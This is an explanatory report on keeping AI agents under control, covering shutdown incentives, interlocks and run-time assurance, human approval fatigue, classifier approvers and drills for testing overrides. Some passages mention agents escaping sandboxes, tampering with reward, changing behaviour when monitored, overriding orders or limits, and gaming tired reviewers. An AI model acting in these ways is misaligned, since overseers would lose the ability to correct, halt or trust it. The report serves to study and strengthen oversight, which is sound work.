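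Other researchers prefer not to rely on uncertainty. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015 for systems that let people correct them or turn them off. They also wanted such systems to avoid deceiving their programmers and to keep safety measures working. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward score can guarantee all of these criteria in every situation it models, including ones where the agent can tamper with its own reward. It proposes instead using separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at a task can outweigh a safety rule. Developers would still have to get a trained model to follow that order.

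The toddler example suggests that unconditional obedience is also the wrong goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes instead that an agent obey shutdown requests in specified circumstances. The car could obey a parent but not the child, and a server agent could obey the on-call engineer but not an intruder. Someone has to specify the circumstances correctly, and an agent that judges for itself whether they apply could wrongly reject a valid order.

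All these models describe an idealised agent that calculates what is best for a person. Language models don't make this calculation before each action, so the game is more useful for showing what can undermine an incentive than for predicting what a particular model will do. Carey suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified part of the program works correctly. A simple halt system outside the model fits this idea well, as long as the agent cannot reach it.

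## Interlocks against machine error and human error

Even with a 35-second halt, the hypothetical agent would take an average of about one irreversible action between going wrong and stopping. Unlike an override, an interlock works without anyone noticing a problem or giving an order. A microwave oven, for example, won't heat with its door open, whatever the cook presses. Interlocks restrict engineers as well as agents, which is annoying when the engineer is right but useful when the engineer is tired and more likely to make a mistake, such as at the end of a night shift.

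### The main kinds of interlock

Limits on rate and amount are the simplest interlocks. They cap the damage from a run of wrong actions without checking whether each action is right. Suppose staff review the hypothetical agent's deletions every morning. If it could delete 40 databases overnight, at a cost of $100,000 each, one misunderstanding could cost $4 million. A limit of two deletions a day would hold the loss to $200,000. The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together. It has to count data as well as commands, because an agent can empty a database one table at a time.

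A required precondition is something that must be true before an action, such as a tested backup before a deletion. Backup programs can report success for months while saving files that nobody can restore, so the interlock should restore the backup on another machine and compare the records. It should also repeat its checks just before the deletion.

Two-person authorisation blocks an action until two people have agreed to it from separate accounts. Armed forces use it for nuclear weapons, and banks use it for large payments. It protects against one careless or dishonest employee, but much less well if the second person approves because the first did, so each person should see the evidence before seeing the other's decision.

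A delay before an irreversible step gives other people time to object, and it works better if it also reveals mistakes. System administrators often disconnect an old server and wait to see who complains before they scrap it, which they call a scream test. If the agent takes a database offline for 24 hours before deleting it, any program that tries to use the database in that time will fail while the database is still easy to reconnect. A program that runs once a year probably won't run in those 24 hours, so the company still needs the backup.

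### A simple controller that takes over

Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, must keep acting, so an interlock that only blocks actions isn't enough. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, backs up a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller performs better, but nobody fully trusts it. A switch monitors the system and, when necessary, hands control to the simple controller, which engineers understand thoroughly. The general approach is called run-time assurance because the checks happen while the system is running.

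The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a driverless cart is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The cart needs

20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. At 30 metres from the wall it is undamaged, but nothing can prevent the crash. If the switch checks ten times a second, the cart travels 2 metres between checks, so the simple controller must take over at 42 metres, or slightly earlier if the complex controller might speed up in the meantime.

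*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends similar designs for AI. Traditional critical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands, and engineers justify such figures by understanding almost everything about how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for trained models, so they would surround the model with simpler guards that monitor it as it runs. A guard can use AI, for example to recognise other cars, but then it needs a simpler guard of its own, and the last guard should be conventional software.

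They acknowledge that guards for many physical systems need AI to perceive their surroundings. The server agent's deletions are easier to guard because an ordinary program can check whether a backup restores correctly. No simple program can check whether an email gives a customer bad advice, so interlocks will protect against errors in some of a general-purpose agent's actions much better than in others.

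### Therac-25: the missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Hospitals had installed only eleven of the machines. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer, AECL, replaced many of these with software checks in the Therac-25.

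On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The software mishandled the correction and set up the much stronger beam that X-ray treatment requires, without the equipment that normally weakens it before it reaches the patient. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient, who died five months later, received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The strong beam had overwhelmed the machine's sensors, so the display showed an underdose, and the operator pressed a key to proceed.

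The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25, but its hardware interlocks prevented any injuries. Leveson and Turner conclude in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that designers should never let a single software error cause a catastrophe. The manufacturer, AECL, offered software corrections, but the US Food and Drug Administration also insisted on a hardware interlock to check the position of the turntable that carried the equipment.

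AECL's safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, with no justification, and left out programming errors. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before the first overdose, and Leveson points out that the company mistook this reliability for safety.

No mechanical interlock can stop a server agent from deleting a database. The nearest equivalent is a separate program, on a separate machine, that has the only account with permission to delete. About thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware safety backups that remain. A deletion interlock would have a similar weakness if it relied on the agent's report that the database was backed up.

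### MCAS: one faulty sensor

Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the nose down when the aircraft was at risk of stalling. Two sensors measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.

On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up more than 20 times, but the aircraft crashed and all 189 people aboard died. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157. Its crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using, but the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

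Bloomfield and Rushby list the MCAS crashes among accidents that arise from interactions between parts of a system. Sensor faults are common, but Boeing had let a single sensor trigger repeated, powerful movements of the tail. It had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

A single sensor is especially unreliable as a warning of rare events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft is about to stall on one flight in 100,000, and that a sensor falsely indicates a stall on one in 20,000. In a million flights there would be 10 real warnings and 50 false ones, so five out of six warnings would be false. If two sensors had to agree, and they failed independently, a false warning would occur once in 400 million flights. Ice or a maintenance error could affect both, so the true rate would be higher. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the program can't determine which.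 With three, it can usually ignore the odd one out.

The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. The new software compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never by more than the pilots can counter with the control column.

### A system that takes over from the pilot

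The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, also flies the aircraft against the pilot's inputs, with much better results. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes a student who lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16. The jet fell from an altitude of more than 3 miles to under 4,400 feet. It would have hit the ground in less than four seconds, but the system rolled it upright and put it into a climb.

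Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it warns the pilot and takes over only if the pilot does nothing. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it hands back control. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override the system.

The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot's work, and only then to prevent collisions. They ranked avoiding interference above preventing collisions because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

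The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these, which would be about 74% of all F-16 deaths. The Air Force had expected it to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service. By December 2026 it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, cited in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and so has an interest in the figure, but a recovery is fairly easy to confirm from flight recordings.

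Avoiding ground collisions also suits automation because pilots almost never intend to fly into the ground. Few actions by an AI agent managing servers are as clearly wrong, though deleting the only remaining backup of a live database is one.

### Who should prevail

These cases suggest that when a person and a machine disagree, which one should prevail depends on what has probably gone wrong, how much time there is, and how good the machine's information is.

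| Likely error | Time and information | Who should prevail |
|---|---|---|
| A slip or misunderstanding by a person or an agent | Waiting is safe, and a simple program can check the facts | Whoever objects, so the action waits |
| A person is unconscious, confused or too slow | Waiting would be disastrous, and independent sources agree about the danger | The machine, until the danger has passed |
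| A faulty sensor or outdated data | The machine's sources disagree or are missing | The person; the machine reports the fault and stops intervening |
| A poor choice of goal | The facts are not in dispute | The authorised person, within the organisation's prohibitions |

Most of the server agent's irreversible actions belong in the first row. Keeping an unwanted database for another day costs almost nothing, so the agent, the interlock and an engineer should each be able to delay its deletion. For the same reason, an authorised order to halt should always prevail. The interlock can still affect how the agent stops, for example by making it finish switching customers to the new database.

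The rule offers no good option when a decision is urgent and the information is poor. The Lion Air crew had little time, and their instruments showed conflicting readings. Designers can only try to keep the system out of such situations, for instance by limiting its operating domain or having it enter a safe state earlier.

### Machines that refuse orders

An interlock covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Some researchers therefore propose that the AI system itself refuse harmful orders. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives the example of a guide dog that refuses to step into the road when a car is coming.

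In the model Mirsky describes, a machine starts with standing goals, such as keeping its user safe. It interprets the user's order, infers the plan behind it and checks whether the plan conflicts with those goals. If it does, the machine can suggest an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the order. Because the machine checks the whole plan, it can object early. A guide robot might find that the next turn is safe but that the route leads to a crossing its user can't manage, which a fixed list of preconditions would probably miss.

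The argument against this is that the machine has to guess what the person intends, and a wrong guess blocks legitimate work. Its judgment may also change with the wording of the request, which makes it harder to test than a fixed rule. An attacker could also manipulate it into refusing a valid order.

A more serious problem is that a machine free to disobey could also override the limits placed on it. One of Mirsky's examples is a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. That might be the right decision, but nobody knows how to build a barrier that lets a machine through only when it has a good reason. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes for bad reasons.

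Distinguishing between refusing to act and acting against someone makes the dispute easier to settle. If the server agent declines to delete a database, the database stays in place, and an engineer can still request the deletion without going through the agent. If the agent locks out the engineer to protect the database, it has taken control. It is reasonable to let an agent decline a task and explain why, but not to let it resist a halt, exceed its permissions or stop authorised people from doing the task another way.

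### Emergency bypasses

An interlock can cause harm by blocking an action that people urgently need, as anti-theft devices did when they disabled cars on the Washington ferries. Most interlocks therefore need a bypass, and the design of the bypass matters as much as that of the interlock.

The organisation should name the people who can use the bypass, and the agent should never be able to use it. Where time allows, two people should have to agree to each use, but in a life-threatening emergency one person may have to act alone. A bypass should lift one condition for one action and then expire, say after an hour. Each use should immediately alert someone who isn't involved. A record of who used the bypass, when and why should be kept on a machine that neither the agent nor the people using the bypass can edit, and someone should review each use by the next working day.

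Routine bypassing undermines an interlock. Suppose an interlock fails to stop only 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests, but staff bypass it for 1 in 20. About 500 times as many dangerous requests would get through as if staff never bypassed it.

False alarms encourage this habit. After a minor fault, the Therac-25 let operators resume treatment with a single key, up to five times before they had to reset the machine. At one clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 faults on some days, so pressing the key was a normal response. The operator in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the faults, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. The rules that many Claude Code users have written to skip approval prompts may reflect a similar habit.

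The organisation should count bypasses and treat a rising number as a fault in the interlock. If staff bypass the same condition every week for good reasons, engineers should correct the condition. Punishing the staff would probably make them look for a way to bypass it that leaves no record.

### Proving that an interlock works

Tests cover only some of the situations an interlock may face, and it takes a very large number of tests to show that failures are rare. A formal proof is a computer-checked mathematical argument that a program has some property for every input the proof covers. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has only about 8,700 lines of code but took experts years to verify.

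AI is making proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team started with existing fuzz tests, which check whether a program crashes on huge numbers of generated inputs. It turned these tests into formal statements that no input up to a certain size would cause a crash, and Claude proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the size limit as 64 megabytes.

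The proofs come to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Nobody has to read the proofs, because a small program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that this checker is itself verified, so it is almost impossible to get an invalid proof past it.

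Even if AI can write proofs on this scale, an interlock is still worth keeping small, because a person has to read the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. "Never crashes" means much the same for every program, but "deletes only what it should" has to be defined for each one, and the definition gets longer as the program does more. A deletion interlock's specification might fit on a page, whereas nobody knows how to write one for a whole general-purpose agent.

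Even short specifications can be wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined 161 reference specifications in a test of AI-written, provable programs and found 80 of them arguably wrong, although the test's creators had accepted them all. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI model that had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

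An interlock's specification could fail in a similar way. A program that never deletes anything satisfies the rule "never delete a database without a tested backup". The specification must also require the interlock to delete a database when all the conditions hold.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the program's environment. The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to a model of one type of processor and of Linux. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes tests of another program with formal proofs. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover. For the deletion interlock, a proof would not show that the backup machine's reports are accurate, that the clock is right or that the agent has no other way to delete data.

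### An interlock for database deletions

The invented company could run its interlock as a small service on its own machine, using the only account that can delete databases. Agents and engineers would both have to send it their requests. It would delete a database only if all of these conditions held:

| Condition | How the interlock enforces it |
|---|---|
| The database is on the retirement list | It reads the list, which the agent can't change |
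| Nothing is using the database | It finds no connections in the past 30 days in the server's log, and no mention of the database in the settings of live programs |
| The right people agree | It requires the owner's approval and, for customer data, separate approval from a second engineer |
| The waiting period is over | It takes the database offline for 24 hours, lets any engineer cancel, and then repeats its checks and deletes during office hours |
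| A tested backup exists | It makes a backup once the database is offline, restores it on another machine, compares the records, and keeps it for 30 days where the agent can't reach it |
| The daily limit allows it | It permits two deletions a day in total, whoever requests them |

If a check fails or returns no result, the interlock keeps the database and alerts the on-call engineer. If the law requires the company to erase data by a certain date, the company would have to start the process more than a month before the deadline, because a backup copy would survive for 30 days.

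Two on-call engineers acting together could skip the waiting period or raise the daily limit for one named database, and the bypass would expire after an hour. Nobody could skip the backup, but engineers would seldom need to, because taking a database offline is enough in most emergencies, including a leak of customer data.

The company could then try to prove that no sequence of requests makes the service delete a database unless, for each condition, either the condition holds or the engineers have validly bypassed that condition. The agent might still be able to erase the disk that stores the database, so the company would have to remove that permission too.

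## How reliably people catch and correct errors

The deletion interlock requires the database owner's approval and, for customer data, a second engineer's. Those approvals add protection only if the people giving them notice when a request is wrong. Experiments suggest they often won't. People defer to machines, lose concentration when errors are rare, and are slow to take over work they have stopped following.

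### Automation bias

Over-reliance on a machine's output, the automation bias that Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions, can be strong even among experts.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

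| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The exact figures may not apply in hospitals, because the suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often.

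People also defer more when a recommendation is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. They may therefore be too quick to approve server commands, whose effects can be hard to work out from the text.

### Loss of vigilance

When nearly every request is harmless, reviewers stop looking closely. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

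Part of the drop may occur because people who approve without reading get through more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than engineers working on their own systems. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was preparing to replace manual approval as the default.

A smaller experiment points to the same conclusion. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

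Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly since the failure. These samples are small, but they suggest that the extra caution people feel after a failure can wear off very quickly.

### Slow takeover

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers need to take back control from an automated car. In a simulator, 26 people sat in a car that drove itself at 70 miles per hour and occasionally signalled them to take over in non-emergency conditions. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had only been watching the road and about 6 seconds when they had been reading. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels nearly 190 metres in 6 seconds.

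These times end when the driver takes control, so they don't include the time needed to drive well again. Similarly, an engineer who takes over from a server agent can type the first command within seconds but could need many minutes to find out what the agent has already done.

An operator may also not realise that they need to take over. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Htin) gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The system controlling engine power malfunctioned, and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disengaged, they couldn't recover the aircraft.

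### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to brake in an emergency only if braking would prevent the crash altogether, and otherwise relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez.

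Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. Vasquez looked up about 1 second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking because they might interfere with Uber's own radar. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Their few checks over about ten months found 18 operators breaking the phone rule, so Vasquez was not the only one.

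The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a human-factors consultancy, calls this division surprising because the NTSB itself accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and did not charge Uber. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family. Htin describes Vasquez as a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system.

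Vasquez broke a clear safety rule, and watching television goes well beyond a natural lapse in attention. But Uber relied on one person's attention as the last safeguard and hardly checked it. A company could make the same mistake by naming an engineer as approver for 200 requests a day.

### How people supervise coding agents

In early 2026, Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. By August they accepted 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they are more willing to object when they can see the whole task.

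A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Interviews give better evidence of fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time.

Some users stop reviewing actions altogether. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's August figures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

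### Automated approvers

Developers who replace the human approver with an AI model, such as Claude Code's classifier, have to balance the model's miss rate (the share of harmful actions it allows) against its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks).

Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage reconsiders the flagged actions. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some harmful actions that the filter had caught. If Anthropic's measured rates applied to the invented agent's 73,000 irreversible actions a year, of which 73 are harmful, the results would be:

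| Classifier | Miss rate | Harmful actions allowed per year | False-alarm rate | Harmless actions blocked per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | About 5 | 8.5% | About 6,200 |
| Both stages | 17% | About 12 | 0.4% | About 290 |

The filter alone would block about 17 harmless actions a day, and a person would have to review them. The company might accept that for irreversible actions. But the miss rates are based on only 52 real cases, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

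The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and found that the classifier performed worse when they were included. Human reviewers usually see the agent's explanation, which may partly explain why they miss errors.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands and people caught 13.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

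*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) attributes errors by LLM permission classifiers to weak judgment, too little information about what an action affects, and unclear rules. As its title indicates, these classifiers make better decisions when they are told exactly what the agent may change. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan started in a mode that uses such a classifier, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

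### Whether agents erode the skill of their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse over time or, in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer".

According to one argument, an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, then asks for a decision. The user has to judge each request as an expert would while trying to finish their own task, so they fall back on quick approvals. They also do less of the underlying work and lose the skill they would need to spot a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails.

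Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a danger specific to trained models. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, training could reward whatever gets a tired person to click "yes", such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. This would make later models harder to supervise.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people evaluate the results of a search engine but have to authorise the actions of an agent, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but not that these would solve the problem, because people need attention and skill to use them.

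Research on automation provides good support for the early steps of this argument. The evidence for skill loss is weaker because much of it comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

Anthropic's data on experienced users are more encouraging. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports, and this share rises to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% of turns to 9%, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise the agent, from approving each step to intervening when something needs correcting.

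That may be a better use of their attention, but the data don't show how many errors they missed. Some of the increase in interruptions would happen even if people gained no skill, because someone who approves every step has less reason to interrupt. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no better at finding hidden defects.

Stepping in could also suit most of the invented agent's 9,800 reversible daily actions, but not its deletions.

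### The reviewer's load

If an engineer spends 3 minutes reviewing each of the 200 irreversible actions the hypothetical agent requests a day, the reviews take 10 hours. Over a full year, that is about two full-time jobs. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would see a harmful one every five days on average, after about 50 hours of reading harmless ones.

A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time and finish in minutes. The company would probably not notice until something went badly wrong.

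If reviewers caught 13.6% of the harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, 63 of the 73 a year would get through. If they caught half, 36 or 37 would. To reach the company's target of one case in ten years by review alone, they would have to catch 729 of 730, and none of the reviewers in these experiments came anywhere near that rate.

Giving reviewers more time might help them catch errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But reviewing 200 approval requests a day at 10 minutes each would take over 33 hours.

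The amount of review people must do also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems with nearly the same accuracy when working alone. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. A company choosing between agents should therefore compare how much review each needs as well as its accuracy.

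### Which remedies have been tested

The rule for when to ask reduces the number of requests by leaving out mistakes that would do little harm, but fewer requests don't automatically lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions.

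| How the participants gave permission | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, people should have refused 7 of the 10 requests, but they approved nearly half of those. Participants who wrote rules mostly chose "ask me" (114 of 140 rules), then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The sessions were too short to cause much fatigue, so reducing the number of requests could still help over a full working day.

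In medicine, better explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Showing people what a command will do and whether it can be undone seems more promising than having the agent justify itself, but this is still a proposal, with no measured benefit so far.

Planting known errors in the work people review has somewhat better support. Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing this and giving reviewers who miss the errors a break or more training. The closest test is an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which showed programmers their results after the first three tasks. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

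The invented company could plant four harmful requests a day, which would take reviewers 12 minutes in total. Software would have to block these requests even if a reviewer approved them. The company could then measure its reviewers' catch rate on about 1,460 planted requests a year, compared with 73 real harmful ones. Reviewers would also see harmful requests more often, which might keep them more alert.

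Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and having them regularly do the work by hand, but they don't report measuring how either affects the supervision of agents. Anthropic's results suggest that rotation can help only so much, since even fresh reviewers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. The case for manual practice is a little stronger. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, which shows that skill matters but not how much practice it takes to maintain.

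A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches half of the harmful requests, together they catch 75%. After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and added a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but nobody measured how many more hazards the operators noticed.

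In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, or about 5%. The testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The invented company would probably gain more from a second reviewer who checks different evidence, such as the log of which programs still use a database, than from one who rereads the same request.

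## Testing whether an override works

Reviewers will miss some harmful requests, so the company also needs to know that its overrides work. An override has five successive steps: someone or something detects the problem, a person or program decides to act, the order goes out, the agent's activity ends, and the system reaches a safe state.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five links work 90%, 95%, 99%, 99.5% and 95% of the time. If they fail independently, the whole chain works only about 80% of the time. Making the fourth link, the halt, work every time would barely change that. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026, staff acknowledged the alert promptly, but the automatic stop failed.

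### A test for each link

To test whether monitoring detects faults, engineers run a harmless program that imitates a faulty agent, for example by deleting dummy databases unusually fast, and measure how long the alert takes. They should vary the fault, because a monitor tuned to bursts of deletions may miss an agent that deletes one wrong file an hour. According to *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a capable agent may recognise that it is being monitored and change its behaviour, so agents should have no access to the monitor's findings.

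Testing the decision to stop a system requires an unannounced drill, since people who expect an alert respond faster. Staff should know that drills happen, but not when. The on-call engineer gets a realistic alert at, for example, 3 a.m., and the organiser separately times the acknowledgement and the order to stop. OpenAI's responders investigated the alert of 27 June 2026 and mistakenly advised against stopping the run, an error that acknowledgement times alone would not reveal. Some drills should use alerts that don't justify halting, or staff may learn to halt the system every time.

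The organiser tests sending by switching off whatever the engineer would normally use, such as the company's chat system or login service, and checking whether the order still gets through. Some orders have to go to outsiders. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that whoever has technical control of a shutdown mechanism may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. If the invented company rents its servers, a drill should include phoning the hosting provider at night. The organiser should also test any automatic trigger, and send an order from an unauthorised account to check that the system rejects it.

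A halt that stops one idle agent may not stop a thousand busy ones. Under full load, the halt order may wait in a queue behind other commands, and software that keeps services running may restart the halted agents. Stan, citing Bloomberg, adds that large models run across data centres built to avoid single points of failure. Testers should therefore halt the system at the heaviest load the company expects, using a replica if a halt would disrupt customers. They should measure the time from the order to the agents' last action, as recorded by the databases the agents were changing. OpenAI's 35-second figure refers to model output, which may stop before the last command finishes running.

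A real shutdown can also serve as a test if staff measure how long it takes. Anthropic once shut down two models for every user worldwide to comply with a US export-control directive, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

After a halt, testers have to search for anything that survived it. *Safe AI Evaluation* points out that saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings can affect other agents and programs after the original run has ended. Testers can compare the running programs and scheduled jobs with a list made before the agents started, then check again an hour and a day later. They should also try every credential the agents held, including any that sub-agents received. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which withdrawing one credential invalidates every credential derived from it. But another organisation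 can't refuse a copied credential until its systems receive notice of the withdrawal, so testers should record how long the first and last refusals take.

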